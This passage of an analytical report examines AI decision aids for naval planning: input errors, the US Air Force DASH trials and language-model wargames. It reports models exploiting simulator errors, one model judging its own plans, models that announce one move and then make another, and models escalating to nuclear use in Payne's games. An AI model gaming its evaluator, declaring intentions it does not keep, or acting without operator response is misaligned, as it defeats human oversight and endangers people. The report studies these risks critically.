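If a program has only one field for defensive strength, the natural choice is to enter the average, 2.5. The program then calculates that 4.5 shots will get through. Only 3 are needed to disable all three defenders, so it predicts that the attack will do so with a seemingly comfortable margin. But no defender actually stops 2.5 shots. The attack disables all three ships half the time and none the other half, and when it disables none, the attackers have used up their salvo and face three undamaged opponents. On average, the attack disables 1.5 ships, half as many as the program predicts.

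The error arises because losses can't exceed three ships. If the defense is weak, 9 shots get through, but 6 of them achieve nothing because the other three disable every ship. Averaging the input before running the equation lets those 6 wasted hits offset the salvo that fails completely. Running the equation once for each possible value and examining the results separately avoids this error.

Using the average can reverse a recommendation. Suppose the commander could wait for a fourth ship, which would bring the salvo to 16 shots. Even against the strong defense, 4 shots would then get through, enough to disable all three defenders. A program that uses the average predicts three ships disabled under either plan, so it recommends attacking now. With the same equation and intelligence, a program that runs both values predicts that attacking now succeeds half the time and waiting succeeds in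 both cases, so it recommends waiting. Hughes similarly concludes that, for fleets in general, more ships or tougher ones are the best protection against poor scouting, his term for finding and tracking the enemy. In this example, waiting delays the attack and uses a ship that another task may need.

Adding probabilities does not necessarily fix the problem. A program might treat each defender's strength as a separate coin toss. The attack would then fail only if all three were strong, a one-in-eight chance, so the program would report an 87.5 percent chance of disabling all three. That figure looks more careful than an average, but it is also wrong, because a single unknown fact determines whether all three ships have the strong defense or none do.

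Armstrong (2005), in *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat*, added chance to the number of accurate shots each ship fires, the number of incoming shots it stops and the damage from each hit. In one of his examples, each side has six identical ships, and the fixed equation predicts that both sides lose all of them. With chance included, each side has a 54 percent probability of losing every ship, a 45 percent probability of losing some but not all and a 1 percent probability of losing none. Armstrong found that the two versions usually gave similar average losses, but that the average alone could be "highly misleading" about the likely outcome. In the three-ship case, the fixed equation also gets the average wrong, because the uncertainty applies to all the defenders at once and does not cancel out between them.

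Armstrong's later paper, *A verification study of the stochastic salvo combat model*, compared his formulas with simulations of 486 scenarios. The formulas generally performed very well, but were less accurate when the missiles tended to succeed or fail together. A mistaken estimate of a whole class of ships causes the same problem in an extreme form, so a staff should ask which events the program assumed to be independent when it calculated any probability.

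A useful display would show the commander that the attack has even odds of disabling all three ships or none, and that the outcome depends on whether a defender can stop more than three shots. It would give the date and source of that estimate and show that a fourth ship removes the dependence. The commander might still attack at once. Armstrong's results suggest that a stronger force should look for predictable conditions, while a weaker one may do better where the outcome is uncertain, because it needs luck. A commander who sees only "three ships disabled" cannot judge whether even odds are the "good prospect" that Nimitz asked for before Midway.

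### A checker that is usually wrong when it objects

One response to bad inputs is to check them with software. Suppose a database holds 1,000 target records, of which 20 are wrong. The software flags 90 percent of the wrong records, which is 18, and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the 980 correct ones, which is 49. It therefore flags 67 records, of which 18 are wrong, and misses 2 errors.

Nearly three in four flags are false, even though the checker catches nine in ten errors. Good records outnumber bad ones 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of the good records produces more flags than catching most of the bad ones.

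The checker is still well worth having, because a flagged record has a 27 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 2 percent for a record picked at random. If a proper check takes half an hour, a staff can check every flagged record in about 34 hours, while checking the whole database would take 500.

The officer who checks the flags has about a one-in-five chance of finding that the first five are all false, and each check takes half an hour and delays the plan. After a few weeks, dismissing a flag after a quick glance will seem reasonable, and almost three times in four it will do no harm. The benefit of a true flag is also hard to see, because avoiding a strike on the wrong building produces no visible event.

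If the staff dismisses every flag, 20 wrong records stay in the database instead of 2. The 18 that were flagged may now look safer, because the file shows that an officer reviewed and cleared them. One wrong record can cause a disaster, which is why the age of the target record matters in the Minab school case.

The flags become even less reliable as the records improve. If the staff cleaned up the database until only 5 records were wrong, the same checker would raise about 54 flags, and only about one in twelve would be right. If a stricter setting mistakenly flagged only 1 percent of good records but caught only 70 percent of the errors, it would raise about 24 flags on the original database, 14 of them right. Officers would have more reason to take those flags seriously, but the checker would miss 6 errors instead of 2.

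Making each flag quicker to resolve would probably help more. A flag that comes with its reason, such as a recent image that conflicts with the description on file, may take two minutes to settle instead of thirty. The software can also list the records with the gravest possible consequences first and require a written reason for dismissing their flags. None of this catches the 2 errors among the 933 records without a flag, so the absence of a flag should never count as validation.

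### Five faults in the inputs

The cause of an input error largely determines whether more computation can help with it.

| Fault | What it could mean in the three-ship case | Does more computation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | The defenders have had a refit since the last report | Partly. Software can widen an estimate as it ages, but only a new observation can narrow it |
| Missing | There is a fourth defender that nobody has reported | It can find an empty field, but not a ship that no sensor has picked up |
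| Misidentified | One of the three "defenders" is a merchant ship | Only if there is separate evidence to compare |
| Deliberately deceptive | The enemy has made a strong defense look weak | Not reliably, and it can add false confidence |
| One source counted several times | Three reports of a weak defense all repeat the same original | Yes, if each report carries its origin |

Stale data are hard to spot when a database records only the date someone entered a fact. If an officer copies a three-year-old description into a new file today, the new record will have today's date.

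The program needs a number to run, so it rarely leaves a field empty. It may insert a typical value for the class of ship, and the guess then looks the same as a measurement. An unreported ship causes a larger error. With a fourth defender and the average value of 2.5, the salvo disables two of four ships instead of all three.

Ghigliotti, Sprinkle and Tesch (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Multi-Mission Resource Allocation Tactical Decision Aid*, consider this problem for a carrier strike group. Their planning aid, a student concept that they did not build, would take the enemy's proximity, capability and intent among its inputs, and they say it would need enormous amounts of accurate data. When some inputs were unavailable, it would warn the user and keep offering courses of action, with a lower statistical confidence. The warning is sensible, but a commander who sees only that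 confidence has dropped from 80 to 60 percent does not know whether the missing input concerns fuel or the enemy's position.

Misidentification is the most serious of the five faults legally and morally, but the salvo equation does not account for it. If one of the three ships is a merchant vessel, disabling it still counts as a third of the success. Running the model again with the same label gives the same answer, but evidence from another source can help. In one of Ghigliotti and colleagues' fictional scenarios, an aircraft reports a fault code and the tool recommends continuing the flight home. The person in charge is still uneasy after rereading the tool's confidence estimate, so they call a trusted contact in the maintenance shop, who can provide information that the estimate cannot.

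Most statistical methods assume that errors point in different directions and partly cancel. A deceiver pushes them all the same way, so more data can make a false conclusion look firmer. Software can search for inconsistent reports, but an enemy who knows about the check can try to satisfy it. Johnson (2019), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Support of Decision Superiority*, distinguishes naval tactics from other uses of AI, such as self-driving cars and market analysis, partly because the adversary deliberately obscures the picture. Her project at the Naval Postgraduate School recommended AI methods for naval decision aids but left the effect of incomplete and inaccurate data on decisions to future research. This is a large omission because a decision aid's value at sea depends on that effect.

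Counting one source several times is the easiest error to work through in numbers. Suppose the staff starts with even odds that the defense is weak, then receives a report that is twice as likely to appear if the defense is weak as if it is strong. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the odds become 2 to 1, a 67 percent probability that the defense is weak. Three such reports, if independent, would raise the odds to 8 to 1, or 89 percent. If all three repeat one original, the correct figure is still 67 percent. A system that treats them as independent would calculate 89 percent, and two more copies would raise that to 97 percent. Language models could make this worse if their summaries go back into the database as new reports.

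### Remedies and their costs

Replacing single values with ranges would have prevented the error in the three-ship case. The extra computing is manageable. Ten uncertain inputs with a low and a high value each give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million, which a fast computer can handle. The greater burden is on analysts, who have to supply each range and the odds within it, and who under pressure can invent a range as easily as a single number. They must also say which inputs vary together, or the program will repeat the coin-toss mistake. If analysts set the ranges honestly, the ranges may be so wide that the options overlap and the program cannot rank them. This may frustrate a commander, but a firm ranking would be false in that case.

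Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. At a minimum, every input needs its original source and the date of the observation. Officers have to record this information when they enter the data, which is when they are busiest, and a single system that drops it can leave the record incomplete for every later system. Intelligence agencies may also refuse to name their sources to a planning staff in order to protect them. A code showing that two reports share an origin, without revealing it, would be enough to prevent double counting.

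The third remedy is a sensitivity test, in which the staff changes an assumption until the recommendation reverses. In the three-ship case, the prediction of complete success holds as long as each defender stops no more than 3 shots. The intelligence estimate includes 4 as a possibility, so the plan depends on an unsettled fact. Ghigliotti and colleagues suggest that a planning aid should show which factors had the greatest influence on each option. A display for commanders would also need to show first the assumptions that could reverse the advice within the range of the intelligence estimate, because some influential factors, such as the number of friendly ships, may not be in doubt.

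Testing one assumption at a time can miss errors that change the result only in combination. With the average defense of 2.5 shots per ship, the equation still predicts three ships disabled if 11 shots arrive instead of 12. It predicts the same if all 12 arrive and each defender stops 3. If both errors occur, only 2 shots get through and one defender survives. Wargames can reveal some of these combinations because an opponent has a motive to look for them.

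Few general rules seem able to replace sensitivity testing. Hughes describes a thesis by Aristomenis Lalis, who varied the inputs of the salvo model to look for general rules about which qualities of a warship matter most. The relative advantage of better scouting or a more alert defense depended on the case, often on many or all of the other inputs. Hughes called this a disappointment, though it did not surprise his Navy friends. He names two exceptions, that greater numbers are generally an advantage and that a force often needs to attack effectively first. A staff therefore has to repeat its sensitivity tests for every plan, and again whenever an important input changes.

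The tests also show which missing fact is worth collecting. Another look at the defenders' equipment could settle the choice between attacking now and waiting for the fourth ship, while a more exact count of hits against a weak defense would not affect it. But every other report in the plan gets older during the wait for that look.

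## The US Air Force's DASH trials of AI and human planners

The US Air Force's 2025 Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) were three trials in Las Vegas that compared plans from AI tools with plans from military operators. They are the most direct public comparison of AI and human courses of action. In the third trial, evaluators found 97 percent of the best tool's options workable, compared with 48 percent of the humans' options.

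The human planners were mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to tasks during a fight. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the method. The battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual equipment while software developers watched. Over two weeks, the developers wrote programs to help, tried them in similar scenarios and revised them on the battle managers' advice. Each trial covered one kind of decision.

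### DASH-1 and DASH-2

In DASH-1, held in April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers used tools written by four companies and an Air Force team. The tools had to identify which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something in the battle, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that the average decision took a seventh of the time. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error."

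With the tools, crews produced three times as many solutions and covered more than twice as many problems. That is less than one and a half times as many solutions per problem, so the tools mainly helped crews get to more problems. If "on par" means that the same share of solutions was wrong, there were also three times as many wrong solutions with the tools. The crews did the run without software first, so practice may explain some of the gain, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

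In July 2025, six companies and an Air Force team took part in DASH-2, which was about choosing the best available weapon system for an already identified target. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that leads the trials, says in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software generated ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators took about 16 minutes to generate three. Henley writes in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance" and its output was 30 times that of human-only teams.

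The speed figures disagree. Eight seconds against 16 minutes is a factor of 120. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a factor of about 400 after adjusting for the number of options. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Col. John Ohlund, the team's director, gives a factor of sixteen. The figures may measure different things, such as the software alone and a crew using it, but no public account reconciles them.

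Claude also said that not all of the machine's plans would work. He gave the example of software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. This is compatible with the official claim of parity, since human crews under pressure also propose plans that fail. But if a tool produces 30 times as many plans as humans do at the same error rate, the commander also receives 30 times as many bad plans.

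Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the trials, told DefenseScoop that the software produced some wrong answers because the Air Force had not given it any weather variables. A human planner would consider the weather automatically. A stronger model might flag the missing data, but it would still need to be given the forecast.

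### DASH-3

DASH-3, in September 2025, was the trial that most resembled a fleet staff's planning. Six companies and an Air Force team wrote the tools, which had to plan a main action together with the refueling, surveillance, jamming and other support it needed. The operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, the problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

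*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software generated courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 percent of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. Humans typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard. The organizers watched for hallucinations and observed none, which is encouraging, though the tools had a defined set of documents and figures to work from. The trial was a weaker test of the weather problem from DASH-2 because the simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced closed airfields and delays by hand.

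### Behind the 97 percent

Only one tool scored 97 percent, and the Air Force does not appear to have published the others' scores. Finney told DefenseScoop that the series is meant to show that the process improved, not that one vendor beat another. An average across the tools would have served that purpose better.

Picking the best of several results also tends to inflate the figure. If six equally good tools each had an 85 percent chance of solving any given problem and each faced 20 problems, there would be about a 69 percent chance that at least one scored 95 percent or higher. Luck would matter much less with hundreds of problems, but the public accounts of DASH-3 do not give the number of problems.

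Preparation also helped the 97 percent tool. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that its developers had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that their software could use it. A fleet staff would have to do similar work, and repeat it as its data changed.

The human operators were working outside their normal training, which Ohlund said was deliberate. Most knew the Air Force's air operations, but the problems also involved other services and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had unclassified approximations of the systems and data they normally used, about 20 pages to read beforehand, and an hour under pressure to solve the problems. They often forgot or misremembered what they had read. The material was also new to the software, but software can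 keep all of it available.

A fairer test of planning skill would have included a third group, made up of specialists from each service with a searchable copy of the same 20 pages. If that group had scored 80 percent, most of the gap would have been due to memory and training. The actual conditions are still informative, because an air crew could have to protect a drifting ship in a real crisis.

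According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force itself evaluated the plans. It does not appear to have published the criteria or said whether the judges knew which plans came from software. A test of an older program was stricter, so its result is easier to trust, though less dramatic than DASH-3's. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes an experiment from around 2002 with CADET, a planning aid for army brigades. Nine US officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded plans for five scenarios. The researchers gave CADET's plans the same visual style as the human ones and assigned them to judges at random. The two sets received about the same grades, although CADET's plans took about 20 minutes and the human ones about 16 person-hours.

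A small sample probably does not explain the gap between the human and AI scores in DASH-3. At 19 minutes per option, a crew finishes about three in an hour, so the human score may be based on only a few dozen options. But even if it came from 12 successes in 25, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 30 to 67 percent, still far below 97 percent.

A bigger flaw is that the measure counts options rather than problems. A tool that gave ten options for each of 33 problems would still score 97 percent if all ten options for one problem failed and the rest worked. A crew that offers three options, each with an independent 48 percent chance of working, would have at least one workable option about 86 percent of the time. The crew's options probably share some mistakes, which would lower that figure, and someone would still have to identify the sound one.

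A "viable" rating also covers both excellent plans and plans that would barely work. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a participant whom Henley quotes, called some of the machine's outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. DASH-3 is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can recall and combine unfamiliar data faster and more reliably than overloaded people can, but much weaker evidence that it plans better than a trained staff.

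### Subtle errors and the cost of checking

Breaking Defense reports that Claude described the errors in DASH-2 as subtle rather than blatant. An officer can reject a plan that sends tanks on an air mission as soon as they read it, but a plan that relies on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather looks normal. To find the fault, the officer has to know that cloud affects the sensor, look up which sensor the weapon has, and check the forecast for the right place and hour. The officer has to do this for every plan because the bad plans look like good ones.

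The average time needed to find an error is therefore the time per check divided by the share of plans that are wrong, so a tool's remaining errors take longer to find as it improves. At ten minutes per check, finding an error takes about 33 minutes on average if 30 percent of plans are wrong, and about five and a half hours if 3 percent are.

In DASH-2, two vendors each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The table shows how long one officer would need to check the options, using two invented checking times.

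| Options checked per problem | Total for 20 problems | At 1 minute each | At 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 6,000 | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Top 10 | 200 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| Top 3 | 60 | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Top 1 | 20 | 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The software ranked its options so that staff would not need to check all 6,000. But at ten minutes per option, one officer could not keep up even if they checked only the top choice for each problem. The mistake the officer is looking for may also affect the ranking. For example, software that ignores cloud could put three infrared options at the top.

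The ranking would matter even more under an arrangement Ohlund describes in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, where the computer would make and prioritize all the recommendations and the human would make only some final decisions.

Checking the software's options can also cancel out the time saved. By Claude's figures, the software finished 15 minutes and 52 seconds ahead of the operators. An officer who checks all ten of its options loses that lead if each check takes more than about 95 seconds. The humans' three options should also be checked, which raises the break-even point to about 2 minutes and 16 seconds per check.

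A staff could instead check options one at a time and stop at the first that passes. If options fail independently and each check takes ten minutes, a staff would spend about 14 minutes per problem with a tool whose options are viable 70 percent of the time, and about 10 minutes with a tool at 97 percent. The difference matters much more to a staff that has stopped checking, which would act on a bad plan in 30 percent of cases with the first tool and 3 percent with the second. At 20 problems an hour, that staff would still act on a bad plan from the second tool every hour and 40 minutes on average.

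Software errors often share a cause. According to Henley, one adjustment to one algorithm in DASH-2 would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90, so one fault caused about two-thirds of that tool's bad options. If a fault affects 20 percent of options, a random sample of ten has an 89 percent chance of including at least one affected option. A staff could therefore study ten options closely, write a rule against any fault it found and have software apply the rule to all 6,000. This works only if someone recognizes the fault, and the rule will not catch other faults.

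Grouping similar options would reduce the work further, since many of the 300 options for a problem may be minor variations of one another. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), which covers decision support for ground combat, lists how best to group results for a decision-maker as an open question.

### The 2026 trials

The Air Force continued the series in 2026 but released even less information about accuracy. In May it held a larger trial, MASH, that linked three tools from different developers. One recommended actions, the next matched weapons or other means to them, and the third added supporting forces. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six with the tool. A week's practice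 may account for part of that gain. Ohlund said data analysis was still under way and gave no viability figures.

Henley (2026) adds in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the operators in MASH also served as "expert evaluators," with the developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement is useful for improving the software but poorly suited to evaluating it independently.

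Another DASH trial followed in July. Its teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026). Henley reports that the scenarios included real-time changes to the rules of engagement, but gives no accuracy figures. In the same article, Ohlund says the trials are moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Fleet commanders often face such problems. Several options may be viable, so a yes-or-no verdict on viability does little to help a commander decide which risk to take.

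No full technical report on any of these trials appears to be public. The Air Force probably has much of the material for one, since its researchers collected data on operators' performance and workload in DASH-2 and measured each run in July as it happened. Publishing every tool's scores, the number of problems and the judging rules would resolve most of the questions about the 97 percent figure.

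### What carries over to a fleet staff

In Henley's account of MASH, an Air Force officer calls the software "directly translatable" to the Navy, Marine Corps and Army. The published results do not include a test with a fleet planning staff.

Tools that suggest options planners overlook would probably be useful in naval planning too. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that when he needs sensors he automatically thinks of a surveillance aircraft, though a space system might do the job without putting the aircraft in danger. Naval planners probably have similar habits, and a tool that suggests another service's equipment could help them.

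Subtle errors are also a risk in naval planning, and are likely to be worse in a plan that runs for days. An officer can correctly judge a plan workable on Monday, but it may be unworkable by Thursday because the weather has changed or a ship has broken down.

The gain in speed matters much less. Eighteen minutes is a large share of an hour-long battle problem but only 0.4 percent of a three-day planning effort. A fleet staff also has time to look up what it has forgotten, consult specialists and wargame its options, so it would probably do better than 48 percent. In the Air Force's own framework, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

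The CADET work is a better guide to staff planning, where saving 16 person-hours would matter. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes a trial in which two teams of eight Army officers worked through the same brigade planning tasks, one by hand and one with CADET and other aids. The researchers tested whether the software encouraged planning by recipe and found no evidence that it did. But with only one team using each method, they could not separate the software's effect from differences between the officers. A naval version would need several staffs using each method, a campaign lasting days, and outside judges who did not know which staff wrote each plan.

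## Language models in wargames

A staff wargames a plan to find its weaknesses, so it can learn more from a game its own side loses than from an easy win, which may not reveal any.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, separate wargames that train people from wargames that answer a question. Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Reddie directs a security research lab at the University of California, Berkeley. In their view, a wargame produces information about human judgment, such as which reports the players discounted and why they chose as they did, so the discussion afterwards is essential. They are right about games that study how leaders behave in a crisis. But a staff testing a plan also has questions such as whether the tankers will reach the destroyers before the fuel runs out, and a computer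 may answer those better than a group of officers.

### Three uses for automated wargaming

*Game Theory and Prescriptive Analytics for Naval Wargaming Battle Management Aids* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2022) proposes three uses for automated wargaming. Software could adjudicate moves or play the enemy at the gaming table, help planners at a headquarters develop and compare courses of action, or keep wargaming a battle as it unfolds and recommend what to do next. The Naval Postgraduate School carried out the study for the staff of the chief of naval operations. Its students designed a headquarters aid and a tactical aid, but neither was a working system.

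The headquarters aid, SODA (Strategic Operational Decision Aid), was meant for Indo-Pacific Command. The command's recent wargames had relied mainly on hex maps, dice and charts of relative combat power, and its planners wanted results in minutes. A planner would enter the commander's intent, the intelligence estimate and the number of options wanted. Software agents for the two sides would then fight simulated engagements, and the system would use these to develop courses of action. The same agents would play each course of action many times, faster than real time. The planner would choose and weight measures of performance and effectiveness, and the system would score the options and recommend the highest-scoring one. The output would go straight into the briefing at which the commander approves a plan.

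A planner could also change the weights and score the options again to see whether the recommendation depended on them. This is an advantage over a briefing that shows only the recommended option. Thunderforge is also meant to wargame plans automatically, so commands may soon have something similar.

The tactical aid, WRAID (Wargaming Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Decision Aid), would rerun its wargame as new reports came in. It would list options for the commander and attach a statistical confidence to each assumption about the enemy. In the students' illustrative story, a transport ship must land Marines on an island at night without the enemy noticing, and then a report arrives that a submarine is in the way. A staff planning by hand runs out of time and calls off the landing, but WRAID has already played a case with a submarine there and offers five options.

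The study's writers chose both the surprise and the cases that the software had already analyzed, so the scenario does not support their claim that it "clearly demonstrates the benefits" of AI in planning. A surprise outside those cases would have left the commander with five options for the wrong situation.

Two of the students' requirements also conflict. WRAID has to explain its recommendations on request, but it must also keep its algorithms in a "black box" that nobody, including authorized users, can take apart. The black box is a precaution against an intruder who might change the system's behavior after learning how it works, but it would also leave a crew unable to check the explanations it receives. Johnson and colleagues leave open whether the system should be explainable at all, how long it should wait for an operator to respond to a recommendation, and whether it should act by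 itself if the operator does not respond.

### How a bad plan can pass a machine's test

Planning software can exploit errors in its simulator, and the risk grows with the number of plans it compares. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and the simulator's errors in scoring them are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top-scoring plan will be overrated by about 12 points on average if the staff compares 5 plans, and by about 25 if the software compares 100. Comparing more plans is the main attraction of automation, but it also makes the winning score less trustworthy.

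Testing the winning plan in a second simulator, built by different people, would help show whether it wins only because of an error in the first. Replaying it in the first simulator does not help, because the same error recurs each time. Asking an officer to explain in a few sentences why the plan wins would also help. If the officer answers that enemy ships in the simulation never turn around, the staff has found a fault in the simulator.

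A simulated enemy also tends to reflect its designers' assumptions. In SODA, the same intelligence estimate would guide both the drafting of plans and the simulated enemy's behavior, so each plan would be tested against the assumptions used to write it. A red cell that runs on the planners' model has the same weakness.

A wargame in which one model plays both sides may make a policy look safer than it would be against a different opponent. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) provides an example, although his study had a different purpose. He had language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in a scenario about a threatened alliance, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling, such as alerts and posturing. When GPT-5.2 played Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in the same scenario, the game reached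 the use of tactical nuclear weapons and GPT-5.2 lost after 19 turns. A staff that tested a policy of restraint by having GPT-5.2 play both sides would have concluded that restraint was fairly safe. Each pairing played only one game, so chance may explain part of the difference.

The third problem arises when one model both writes a plan and judges it. Suppose a model overlooks an important fact in 10 of every 100 plans. A judge who independently misses one such mistake in ten would let 1 of those 10 plans through. If the judge is the same model, it may well overlook the same facts, and as many as 10 could get through. SODA would reduce this problem by scoring countable results instead of asking a model for its opinion, although its own agents would produce those results.

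Panda and Reddie suggest a more modest arrangement that avoids most of these difficulties. People still play and adjudicate the game, while a language model suggests enemy responses the players may have missed and helps the game's controllers judge whether an unusual move is plausible. The model can also write background material, prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask, and search the transcripts afterwards for places where the players' stated reasons differed from their decisions. In each of these tasks, a person following the game has a chance to catch the model's mistakes.

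### Early experiments on escalation

The best-known experiments test whether language models playing national leaders make a crisis worse. The worry is older than language models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) cites research on early American attempts to replace human players with computer models, which led to more "rational" play and more use of nuclear weapons.

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, one model played eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The games began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that in these simulations every model escalated at first, none de-escalated during a game, and escalation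 followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base performed worst and was the only model without reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer.

These models are long out of date, and a headquarters would be unlikely to use one without that training. The design has another weakness, which also matters for automating adjudication. After each day, a language model described the consequences of the nations' actions, and the nations responded to that description. Some of the escalation may therefore have come from how the model described events.

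The experiment by Lamparth and colleagues is closer to a naval commander's work, and it compares language models with human players. In the scenario, a US aircraft carrier strike group faces many small Chinese maritime militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The players act as national security officials who recommend rules of engagement to the president, including rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, they learn that the president has used the weapon in its fully automatic mode and that a misfire has caused Chinese casualties, and they plan a response. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate.

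The 107 human players had backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academia, and played in 21 teams. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated whole teams in games without human players, 80 for each version of the experiment. For 13 of the 21 possible actions, a statistical test found no difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the humans chose them. For GPT-4, it found no difference for 8 actions. With only 21 human teams, the test could easily have missed a difference.

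Lamparth and colleagues judge the simulated teams readier than the human teams to escalate in the first move, though the simulated teams also favored an order to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-3.5 let the AI weapon fire by itself more often than the humans did, while GPT-4 tended to use it only for targeting. GPT-3.5 also chose to fire at Chinese vessels in about 23 more games out of every 100 than GPT-4 did, so a staff's choice of model could have changed the advice it received on whether to shoot.

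The most troubling result for military planners came from running the models with and without the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the strike group and avoid escalation, in that order. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels in about 17 more games out of 100. GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it chose each of two orders to hold fire in about 24 fewer games out of 100. Both models were arguably following instructions, since avoiding escalation came last, but an experienced officer might read the same list as a reason to move the carrier away. Commander's intent usually contains conflicting aims, and this experiment suggests that models can differ a good deal in how they resolve them.

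In the simulated discussions, players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to discuss the options. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony." Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome. If current models still behave this way, a staff cannot create a useful red cell by telling one model to play five officers with different temperaments, because all five would give the same opinion.

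### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne, of King's College London, published his experiment in February 2026. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three developers have since released newer models, which may play differently.

Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 games in all. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, that were described without numerical rankings. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more severe one, and only that model was told that the action was accidental.

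At least one side used nuclear signaling in all 21 games, and both sides did in 20 (95 percent). Tactical nuclear weapons were also used in 20 games (95 percent), and 16 games (76 percent) reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases occurred when the accident rule escalated choices by GPT-5.2 that were already extreme.

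| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Share of games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The win counts exclude games that a model played against itself. GPT-5.2's behavior differed most between games with and without a deadline. In games without one, it was restrained and lost to opponents who took advantage of its restraint. When the scenario set a final turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and usually won. Testing it only in games without deadlines would have made it seem cautious.

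Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. The sample is also small, since GPT-5.2's record without a deadline comes from four games against other models. The briefings influenced the models too. One told a player that the opportunity might not come again, another described a leader as unpredictable, and the models repeated both ideas when they gave their reasons. Some of what looks like a model's own tendency is probably a response to its briefing. This still matters to a military staff, because an operation order is also a briefing and usually has a deadline.

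No model in any game chose one of the eight options that gave something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest choice they made was to return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9 percent of actions. Models that were losing at most reduced the violence. Payne suggests that training may make concessions hard to learn, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation, but his data cannot show which explanation is right.

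The models misjudged their opponents. In one game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but it forecast only another threat just before the opponent's move ended in all-out nuclear war. In another, Claude was well ahead with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. Claude often went further than it had announced, which GPT-5.2 attributed to poor self-control but Payne considers deliberate.

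The Gemini case matters for any planning aid that explains its advice. An officer who reads that the software has considered a surprise attack may assume that its recommendation allows for one. A better check is to ask what the software would recommend if the attack were certain. If the plan stays the same, the warning had no effect on it.

### Two replies to the alarm

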